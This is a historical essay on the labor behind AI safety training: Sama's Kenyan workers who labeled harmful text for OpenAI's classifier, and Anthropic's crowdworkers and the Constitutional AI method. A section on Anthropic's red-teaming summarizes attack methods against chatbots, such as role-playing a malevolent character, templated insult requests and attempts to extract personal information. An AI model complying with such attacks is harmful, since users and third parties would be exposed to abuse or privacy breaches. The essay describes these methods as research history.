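In November 2021, OpenAI began sending passages of harmful text to the vendor Sama, whose employees in Nairobi read them and sorted them by category. These workers didn't write example answers or compare outputs, so their work wasn't part of RLHF itself. It is still the best-known labeling in ChatGPT's history, largely because of Perrigo's 2023 TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, all on condition of anonymity, and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips. Both companies confirmed the project but disputed important details.

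### Pay and quotas

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers did the labeling in three teams, one for each subject. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

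OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the labelers were agents, the lowest grade, and earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They received a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 after beating every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour.

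| | Workers and documents, according to TIME | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Said Sama managed pay |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Said it set no targets |
| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 | Said it did not receive the full amount | About $150,000 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time | Understood that Sama offered one-to-one sessions |

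Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74 an hour. It gave Quartz Africa another range, which Condia quotes, of 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month. For 20 nine-hour shifts a month, that is $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, which is close to TIME's range. Even the highest rate is less than half of $3.74. The monthly figures may describe Sama's pay in general, and Sama did not say whether they were before tax.

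Sama also said it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage. But Kenya has no single minimum wage, and Perrigo reports that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than an agent took home. According to Sama, the $12.50 rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, analysts and team leaders, so the difference between it and the workers' wages was not all profit.

The dispute over quotas matters because the quota limited how much care a labeler could take. Seventy passages in nine hours leaves almost eight minutes for each, while 250 leaves about two. OpenAI's spending allows a rough check of the disputed figures. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours of work, or about 1,330 shifts. Labelers would have finished about 93,000 passages in that time at Sama's figure and between 200,000 and 330,000 at the workers' figures. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of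 thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But the three workers who described the higher quota could still be right, since labelers may have missed their targets and several people may have labeled the same passage.

### The image pilot and the end of the contracts

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document lists some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent instructions covering it only after the work had begun. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they showed.

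Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, and gave the image request as the reason. Four employees said their managers gave them a different reason. TIME published a report on the conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators on February 14, and three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The pilot and the report fell in the same month, so Sama may well have acted because of both.

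Managers told the labelers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to harmful material. According to one labeler, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the labels became a filter

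The labels reached ChatGPT by a different route from comparisons:

1. OpenAI chose passages of text and sent them to Sama.
2. Labelers marked each passage with the categories of harm it contained, if any.
3. OpenAI used the marked passages to train a safety classifier, which estimates the probability that a new passage belongs to each category.
4. The classifier checked the chatbot's output, so that the system could stop harmful text before a user saw it.
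5. OpenAI also used the labels in its efforts to remove harmful text from the data on which it trains language models.

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had helped build the filter and clean training data. The filter would pass both a good recipe and a page of random letters, because neither is violent or hateful, but a reward model should score the recipe much higher.

OpenAI described such a classifier in August 2022 in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper sorts harmful text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divides some of these by severity, so that a death threat against an ethnic group counts as worse than an insulting stereotype. It refers to "data vendors" in the plural but names no vendor or country. Sama's labels probably contributed to this classifier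 or an earlier version, given the dates and OpenAI's statement to TIME, but neither source confirms this.

The paper shows why labelers on such a project read so much disturbing text. Harmful passages are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample wastes most of a labeler's time. Markov and colleagues instead used the latest version of the classifier to select passages it rated as probably harmful, along with passages it gave a roughly 50% probability of being harmful. In an experiment, about 40% of the passages selected this way were harmful in some respect, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Someone reading 70 passages a shift would therefore see about 28 harmful ones instead of two or three.

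Labeled passages from customers' use of OpenAI's models also made the classifier better. Markov and colleagues trained one version on about 159,000 public and synthetic examples, and another on the same examples plus 60,000 of these passages. They scored each version on how well it found harmful passages without raising false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Category | Without labeled customer text | With labeled customer text |
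|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Part of the improvement must come from the text itself, which resembled the test data more closely than public data did. But the labels mattered too, since the classifier got worse when the researchers instead added a large amount of machine-written text with automatic labels.

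### Checking the labelers

Markov and colleagues found that they could not judge labelers by how often they were right. If only two passages in a thousand are hateful, someone who marks everything as safe is right 99.8% of the time and finds nothing. For each category, the researchers therefore took ten passages that labelers had marked as harmful, to catch false alarms, and ten that the classifier considered probably harmful, to catch omissions. An auditor at OpenAI labeled the same passages, and the researchers computed

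$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of passages the labeler correctly marked as harmful, *FP* the number marked by mistake and *FN* the number missed. If a labeler marks twelve of the twenty, the auditor agrees with nine of those and finds three more, the score is 18/24, or 0.75. The labeler who marks everything as safe scores zero.

Under this procedure, the auditor is correct by definition. In Coyne's terms, the labelers applied the designers' judgment, much as InstructGPT's labelers did. The designers' standards were also American in some respects. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data came from a US-centered context, and their category for illegal sexual acts mostly followed US law. They also warn that settling disagreements by majority vote can silence people from the groups that hateful text targets.

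The researchers held regular sessions with labelers to discuss difficult cases and rewrote the instructions afterward. One of TIME's documents contains a question about such a case but no reply. In early March 2022, a labeler at Sama asked OpenAI's researchers whether to tag as sexual violence a story in which the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through.

Markov and colleagues wrote that counselors vetted every labeler and explained the risks before the labeler opted in, that vendors provided mental health support, and that anyone could leave the work at any time. If this account includes Sama's labelers, it conflicts with what the four workers told TIME. Markov and colleagues may have relied on vendors' assurances, since OpenAI later described similar provisions to TIME as its "previous understanding" of conditions at Sama.

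The paper's acknowledgments open with "This work would not have been possible without the contributions of data workers" and then thank nine people by name for feedback. On the four-level scale, the paper is "described", one step below the InstructGPT paper of the same year. The paper gives no reason for leaving out the data workers' names, though OpenAI may have wanted to protect people whose job was to read about sexual abuse.

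### How safety labeling became "training ChatGPT"

The comparisons used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 people, mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, and not from the Kenyan labelers. OpenAI had released the first InstructGPT models in beta months before it signed the contracts with Sama. Many accounts nevertheless treat the two jobs as one.

B&T, an Australian trade publication, began its version of the TIME story by reporting that Kenyan workers had "trained" ChatGPT for less than AU$3 a day, though TIME's figure was per hour. In July 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) went further and described the workers as the people who "built" the chatbot.

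Quartz confused the project with Sama's moderation work for Facebook. It reported that OpenAI had used 200 Kenyans to watch harmful videos and that Sama then permanently closed its Nairobi office. TIME counted about three dozen workers on the OpenAI contracts, who read text rather than watching videos. The figure of 200 was the number of jobs Sama cut when it gave up its Facebook contract in January 2023. Sama kept an office in Nairobi, which a 404 Media reporter passed three years later.

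The error also appears in careful writing about labor. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) compares American contractors who earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT with Kenyans who did "similar tasks" for less than $2. The $15 figure comes from the NBC News report that featured Alexej Savreux, one of InstructGPT's labelers. The pay gap is real, but the work differed more than the essay suggests. A reader could conclude that the Kenyans ranked chatbot answers in addition to reading about child abuse.

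The comparison also leaves out the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, which was not far below the $15 that the American contractors received. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI may have paid an agency more than $15 for the Americans' time. Still, a large part of the difference between $2 and $15 came from the gap between what Sama charged OpenAI and what it paid its workers.

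OpenAI has contributed to the confusion. In a statement to ITWeb Africa for *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, a spokesperson described data annotation as one of the company's ways "to collect human feedback" and make its models safer. Tagging a passage as violent is human feedback in the ordinary sense, but a reader who knows the phrase from RLHF would take it to mean something else.

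"Trained ChatGPT" isn't entirely wrong, either. Removing harmful text from training data changes what a model learns, so the Kenyan labels could have affected later models themselves as well as the filter applied to them. But Gizmodo was more exact in a short retelling, writing that the workers read disturbing material to create a filter for ChatGPT, and that the filter also helped remove such material from training data.

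### Kenyans who rated and wrote chatbot text

Kenyans also worked on RLHF itself, but through other companies and with much less documentation. The main example is Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for hiring freelancers around the world. Josh Dzieza's *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a 2023 report for The Verge and New York magazine, describes Kenyans who labeled for Remotasks for $1 to $3 an hour, while Americans generally earned $10 to $25. Much of the work involved images, such as footage for self-driving cars. Labelers saw only code names for projects and seldom knew which company would use the results.

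One Kenyan in Dzieza's report was rating a chatbot's responses on seven criteria. He ran several accounts registered in different countries, took whichever tasks paid best, and had ChatGPT do the rating for him. The developer would have mistaken ChatGPT's ratings for a person's and recorded them under another country. His case is therefore poor evidence that Kenyan judgments shaped chatbots, and it shows why labelers' nationalities are hard to establish.

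Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* also covers Remotasks workers in Kenya, separately from Okinyi and the Sama project. Scale AI closed the Remotasks platform to workers in Kenya in March 2024. It is therefore reasonably certain that some Kenyans rated or wrote text for chatbots, but it is unclear how many did so or which models were trained on their work. This uncertainty matters to the later argument that chatbots picked up some of their vocabulary from African labelers.

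Another kind of chat work in Nairobi is easy to confuse with RLHF. Michael Geoffrey Asia told 404 Media that after annotating pornography for eight hours a day, he worked a second job as the person behind AI "sex bots". An algorithm assigned his personas, and his messages went directly to customers, who he believed were mostly in the United States. A company could save such messages and use them as demonstrations to train a model, but Asia's account doesn't establish that this happened.

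### From anonymous sources to petitioners

OpenAI itself named InstructGPT's labelers, but the Sama workers became publicly known because journalists found them and some later went public. In January 2023, Perrigo's four sources withheld their names because they feared losing their livelihoods. By then, his earlier report on Facebook's moderators had led to a lawsuit against Facebook, and Columbia Journalism Review also credits it with a successful vote to form a union.

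That vote took place in Nairobi on May 1, 2023. Madung (2023), in *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*, counted 200 people at the meeting, all from Sama and Majorel, another outsourcing company. Some had worked on ChatGPT. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the union had more than 150 founding members and was Africa's first for content moderators. Its members included people who had tagged text for OpenAI and a much larger group who had removed posts from social media.

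In July 2023, four workers signed a petition to Kenya's parliament under their own names: Richard Mwaura Mathenge, Mophat Ochieng Okinyi, Alex Mwaura Kairu and Bill Kelvin Mulinya. According to Musau, they complained that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not properly describe the job. They said they had received no psychological support and had developed conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia. Three weeks later, Okinyi told a Guardian reporter that the scenes still came back to him when he was alone or about to sleep (Rowe 2023, *'It's destroyed me completely'*).

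The petitioners wanted parliament to investigate Sama and similar companies and to examine whether the labor ministry had protected their workers. They also asked it to regulate the outsourcing of harmful work and recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. The last request would apply well beyond OpenAI, because reading descriptions of abuse carries the same risk whether the worker is labeling text for a safety classifier or ranking chatbot answers.

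OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that the work was challenging and that the labelers' efforts had been "immensely valuable", but did not respond to the specific claims. Sama denied that it had offered little psychological support, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*, whose title mistakenly refers to a lawsuit rather than a petition. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Sama said that it had left content moderation in March 2023, no longer worked with OpenAI and "did not complete its pilot project" with the company. The claim about the pilot is consistent with the image work but not with the text labeling, since Sama had worked on the text for about four months under three contracts and delivered the labels.

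Parliament seems to have done little about the petition. The EastAfrican, in *More Kenyans take up dispute-riven tech jobs*, found no public inquiry or known change of policy, while the government was directing more Kenyans to the same kind of work. According to Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in technology services, with outsourcing companies such as Sama as a priority. The government therefore had a reason to avoid driving these companies away.

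Labelers' groups kept drawing attention to the issue. Mathenge co-founded Techworkers Community Africa and, as Rest of World reports, used a data request to find out what a former employer, the outsourcing company Teleperformance, had kept about him. After a month, the company sent very little, and some of it was inaccurate. The Data Labelers Association, of which Asia is secretary general, campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict nondisclosure agreements. These agreements also limit the historical record, because they keep labelers from telling historians what their projects involved.

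The association has since turned to how outsiders write about its members. In October 2026, it scheduled a public webinar with the Planetary AI Lab. ISOC LIVE announced the event as *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026).

### The lawsuits and Sama's liquidation

The main Kenyan lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, not the OpenAI contracts, but they bear on whether people who label data for a foreign company through a vendor can sue that company. Meta argued that Kenya's labor court had no authority over it because it was neither based nor trading there. Musau reports that the court rejected this argument in February 2023. In April, another ruling allowed a case over dismissals to proceed against both Meta and Sama. According to Reuters' *Court rules Meta can be sued in Kenya over alleged unlawful redundancies* (2023), that case had grown from 43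 moderators to 184.

The moderators' lawyers claimed that the dismissals were punishment for organizing, and that Majorel had told its recruiters to avoid people who had worked at Sama. If true, this would help explain why Perrigo's sources had been afraid to give their names.

In September 2025, technology workers asked Kenya's High Court to stop the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024. They argued that the bill resulted from lobbying by technology companies and outsourcing firms after the lawsuit against Meta and Sama, and that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*).

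Sama remained dependent on Meta. In January 2023, it had announced that it would stop content moderation and all language work to focus on labeling images and video. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama gave notice to 1,108 employees in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. Most of them had been training AI systems. Hapa Kenya (2026) quotes the Oversight Lab, a digital rights group, which compared the layoffs to those of more than 250 Facebook moderators in 2023 and counted nearly 2,000 affected workers in all.

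Thirty former moderators later sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, an average of 120 million each, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. On November 9, 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told its creditors in writing that it was winding down and selling its assets. Eight days later, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the moderators' dispute with Meta was still unresolved.

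Workers who win a case against Sama may now collect little money, so the rulings that let them sue Meta matter more. The liquidation could also affect what historians can learn about the OpenAI project, because only four people signed the 2023 petition, and Sama's payslips and project files are probably the fullest record of who else read and tagged the text.

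## Anthropic's crowdworkers and the move to AI feedback

In November 2021, the month OpenAI began sending harmful text to Sama, Anthropic began collecting conversations in which paid Americans tried to make a chatbot produce such text. These labelers, whom Anthropic's papers call crowdworkers, also asked the chatbot for ordinary help and chose the better of its replies. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaced the crowdworkers' judgments about harm with a model's. The method is important early evidence that RLHF could work with fewer labelers, but it still used more than 135,000 human comparisons.

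### Conversations with few rules

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave workers a chat window instead of a fixed list of prompts. Workers could make any request that involved only text. They then read two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

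Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset. OpenAI, by contrast, had screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement with its researchers.

The researchers gave workers some guidance, including a page of examples and an instruction never to reward a model for making things up. If a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, "$317" was a terrible reply because the model could not look up fares. A good reply gave a rough estimate and advised the user to try a search engine. The researchers also discussed hard cases with regular workers on Slack and suggested things to try, such as asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta.

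The example page asked workers to check specific factual claims, but the researchers did not expect them to do much checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

| Model that workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before training on these comparisons | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Model that offered only its highest-scoring replies, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
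| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the last of these stages, workers' choices helped train the models they talked to in later weeks. Workers hired through Upwork could also edit a reply, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of that stage's data.

### Twenty people and most of the data

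Anthropic recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, from US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated only that group. They assessed the sophistication and variety of the workers' conversations but did not grade their choices, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They then invited the best workers to a Slack channel and added people from Upwork after similarly light vetting. This gave them about 30 regular workers, half from each site.

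Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. Upwork's hourly pay made it easier to get very good ones, but Mechanical Turk workers still supplied 80% to 85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week. The researchers say they tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and they raised the rate when workers reported that some models were slow to reply.

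If 20 people made 80% of all 162,000 comparisons, each made about 6,500 on average. The group changed during the project, so the true figures may differ, but it was a small group to rely on for collective judgment. In Coyne's terms, its members had more authority over the model's behavior than InstructGPT's labelers, though they were not a representative sample of the public.

Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this was 26% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, about half the figure for OpenAI's closely supervised summarization labelers in 2020. The two tasks differed, however, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their examples were unusually hard.

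Anthropic's researchers considered the usual quality check, comparing each worker's labels with a set of approved answers, but it didn't suit open conversation. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because the replies were harder to tell apart. Frequent changes to the models also made the scores hard to compare.

The low agreement seems to have done limited damage. The researchers tested their reward model on comparisons they had written themselves, and it picked the answer they considered better 86% of the time. When another group tested people on the same comparisons, the average was 75%. Many of the workers' individual errors probably canceled out in training, although the reward model had also received some preference training before being trained on their choices.

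Errors that workers shared would not cancel out. In the three cases where the reward model was most confidently wrong, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Workers who seldom checked facts would have had trouble training it to do otherwise.

### People who invented attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 workers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. All but 17 of the workers came from Mechanical Turk. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each.

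Before each attack, workers wrote a short description of their plan. They then talked with the model, usually for up to four turns, and chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Showing two replies doubled the chance of finding a failure and produced comparisons for training a reward model. At the end, workers rated their success from 0 to 4.

These workers had to devise the situation as well as judge the result. The researchers gave them a few sample topics and left the rest open. Some workers asked for insults or advice on violence, others tried to draw out misinformation subtly, and 916 attacks were attempts to get people's personal information. When reviewers later sorted a sample of attacks into 20 categories, they often had to use the category "Other". A ranking task could not have produced this material, because someone else has already written the prompt.

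The quality of the attacks varied. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a chosen letter for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues say Mechanical Turk encouraged this by paying per task. No worker attacked the models' ability to write code. The researchers also found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, but it was missing from the data.

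Workers on Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. Workers on Upwork received $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues put the total cost of the workers at $60,000 or more, about $1.50 per attack. This was at most about a tenth of the dataset's full cost, which included engineering and computing.

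Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a demographic survey. About four-fifths were white and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. The results table matches the one Bai and colleagues had published for their general workforce, so the two projects evidently surveyed the same people.

The researchers interviewed content-moderation professionals about protecting workers. The researchers then warned participants about the content, let them avoid any topic and suggested breaks. They were more careful with a second job, in which Upwork workers read and rated 1,000 attacks written by other people. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour without quotas, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a Slack channel with the researchers. These conditions differed greatly from Sama's quotas, though Sama's employees read disturbing text full-time.

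Fifteen reviewers returned 49 wellbeing surveys. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several wrote that they enjoyed the work. The results are reassuring about that small group but are little evidence about the 307 Mechanical Turk workers, who did most of the attacking, were paid per task and did not take this survey.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

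In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues asked how far a short list of written principles could replace labelers' judgments about harm. The training went as follows:

1. The researchers used labelers' helpfulness comparisons to train a model that tried to help with almost anything, including harmful requests.
2. They gave this model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app.
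3. They had the model criticize its answer according to a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, then rewrite the answer. They repeated this until they had four revisions.
4. They trained a fresh language model to imitate the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
5. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" read both, with one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and estimated which was better.
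6. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI judgments of harm and on labelers' judgments of helpfulness.
7. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

Under one principle, the model chose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic's researchers wrote this kind of instruction for a model, while OpenAI's researchers wrote it for labelers. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redo them.

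The critiques were often inaccurate. In one example, the model had already refused to help with shoplifting, but a later critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

AI judgments also differed from labelers' in form. A labeler's comparison normally enters training as a choice of A or B, but the feedback model gave a probability *p* that A was better, and the researchers trained on the probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is then

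$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.75 gives a gap of about 1.1. The number is only the model's estimate, and nobody polled people to obtain it.

Training on probabilities worked much better than training on choices alone. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, however, it nearly always gave one answer a probability near 100%, which pushes the gap toward infinity. The researchers therefore restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

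### Which labels the method replaced

People supplied much of the material even after the change.

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Ordinary prompts for the imitation stage | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |
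| Comparisons of finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

Labelers thus made 43% of the comparisons behind the reward model. They had also written 23% of the harmful prompts, during the earlier red-teaming project. The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as "the only human oversight", which is accurate for judgments of harm but not for the whole assistant. Elsewhere, Bai and colleagues call their reward model a human/AI hybrid.

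The researchers also used earlier labelers' judgments to evaluate the method that replaced some of those labelers. To see whether extra revisions or extra principles helped, they scored the results with reward models trained entirely on human comparisons.

### Anthropic's reasons

The researchers gave four reasons for the new method. They wanted to use AI to help people supervise other AI systems, partly because future models might do work that people could not easily judge. They wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it. They wanted readable training goals, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, and they wanted to change those goals without collecting new labels each time.

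"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" mentions only near the end that its method might benefit workers, by removing the need for "an army of human red teamers" doing "rather unsavory work". The same passage warns that developers who need less human feedback could release models that people have hardly observed.

According to the main explanation, Anthropic's earlier assistant gave canned refusals because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, but the researchers' design probably caused much of the problem. Anthropic had asked the workers only which reply was more harmful, and a reply that says nothing rarely seems the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues later acknowledged that the instructions probably favored evasion. According to the April paper, workers also steered red-teaming conversations toward bad behavior, so the data seldom showed a good way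 to handle a harmful request.

This history also weakens the comparison between human and AI feedback. Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained with AI feedback less harmful than the one trained on human judgments of harm. But for this test they had new instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The older assistant had learned from labels collected under the old instructions, while the researchers had written the new method's principles with evasion in mind. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had given labelers and the feedback model the same instructions, then trained one assistant on each set of judgments.

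### Are labelers dispensable?

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) provided better evidence that AI can replace labelers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback could improve a model even when the AI labeler was the same size as that model, or an exact copy of its starting version. They got better results than with their standard form of AI feedback when they dropped the separate reward model and took scores directly from an existing language model during reinforcement learning.

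The objection that AI feedback only recycles labelers' earlier work is largely true of Constitutional AI's starting model, helpfulness judgments and many of its prompts, but less true of its harm judgments. In the basic version, the feedback model was a language model that had never been through RLHF, guided by principles and worked examples from the researchers. What it had learned about harm came mostly from the text it was trained to predict. Only the version that reasoned in writing used a feedback model trained on labelers' helpfulness comparisons.

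A developer might also use one group's judgments to build a system that no longer needs that group. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually train for helpfulness without human feedback too, starting from a plain language model and extensive prompting. They left this for future work and said their ultimate aim was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it.

People are harder to replace as the standard against which AI labels are checked. Liu and colleagues treat an AI judgment as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one answer over another. This raises the questions of how closely the stand-in matches people's preferences and how its biases affect the trained model. Answering the first requires some human judgments, though far fewer than training a reward model from scratch. Liu and colleagues also describe 2026 research on combining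 plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data.

The evidence from 2022 and 2023 supports replacing many of the labelers' routine comparisons with AI feedback, but it doesn't show that labelers are dispensable. Still, at least some of the AI judgments used in Constitutional AI were not derived from labelers' judgments.

### From crowdworkers to paid experts

Lambert writes in the textbook's chapter *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The largest recent public collections of human preferences for model training come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Developers can also obtain comparisons without paying labelers, by showing chatbot users two answers and recording which one they choose. They may use some of these comparisons only to evaluate models.

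Other tasks need no preferences. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and reward the model for a correct one, an approach that Liu and colleagues present as an extension of RLHF. Developers can also build comparisons automatically. In one of Lambert's examples, a model writes a poem about a goldfish twice, once with an instruction to begin every sentence with "g" and once without. The poem that follows the instruction becomes the preferred answer to the full request, so nobody has to compare the two. Where no program can check an answer, a model can grade it against a rubric, but someone still has to decide what the rubric includes.

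According to Lambert, the other main uses of human data are now prompt writing and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. The revenue of Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, suggests how large the market for such work has become. It was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% came from AI model developers. Mercor's contractors, who evaluate models' answers, include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates.

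Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $410 million for those six months. Anthropic's whole red team had cost about $60,000. The comparison shows that the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept buying human judgment after they adopted AI feedback. The report doesn't separate Mercor's sales of training data from its sales of evaluations, so it's unclear how much of the money paid for RLHF comparisons.

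Mercor expects the demand to last. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced a $750 million investment valuing the company at $20 billion, Foody (2026) argued that better models increase the need for specialized knowledge. Foody runs Mercor and so has a commercial interest in this view. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also wants Chinese developers as clients.

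Mercor has also prepared for a future with less human feedback. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that Mercor's chief executive had backed, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Deeptune designs simulated software in which models learn by completing tasks, and some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain areas. People may still design the tasks and define success, but that is less like RLHF than choosing between two answers.

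### Whom the papers thank

Anthropic's three 2022 papers are all rated "described" on the four-level scale. Each names the employees who managed or supported the labeling, but none names a labeler.

| Paper | Labelers in the acknowledgments | Employees credited with labeling or worker support |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless assistant | None | Jackson Kernion, Ben Mann and others |
| Red teaming | None | Liane Lovitt, Jackson Kernion, Josh Jacobson and others |
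| *Constitutional AI* | Workers at Surge AI, Mechanical Turk and Upwork, as a group | Jackson Kernion |

Kernion led the evaluation and management of crowdworkers for the assistant, and Mann led the design of the interface they used. These credits are more specific than OpenAI's for the same kind of work. Of the three papers, only the one that replaced some labelers with AI feedback thanks the labelers. Its acknowledgments credit the vendor's and platforms' "staff and workers" with "providing most of the data for our research".

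The red-teaming paper includes a datasheet, a standard set of questions about where a dataset came from. The datasheet names two research groups at Anthropic as the dataset's creators. It mentions the crowdworkers and their pay under a later question about who took part in collecting the data.

Anthropic may have left out the workers' names for privacy, since it had told them that it might publish their conversations without attribution. The published data identifies each red-teamer by number, so readers can tell which attacks came from the same person. OpenAI named its InstructGPT labelers but didn't report which work each of them did.

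## From named labelers to unnamed vendors

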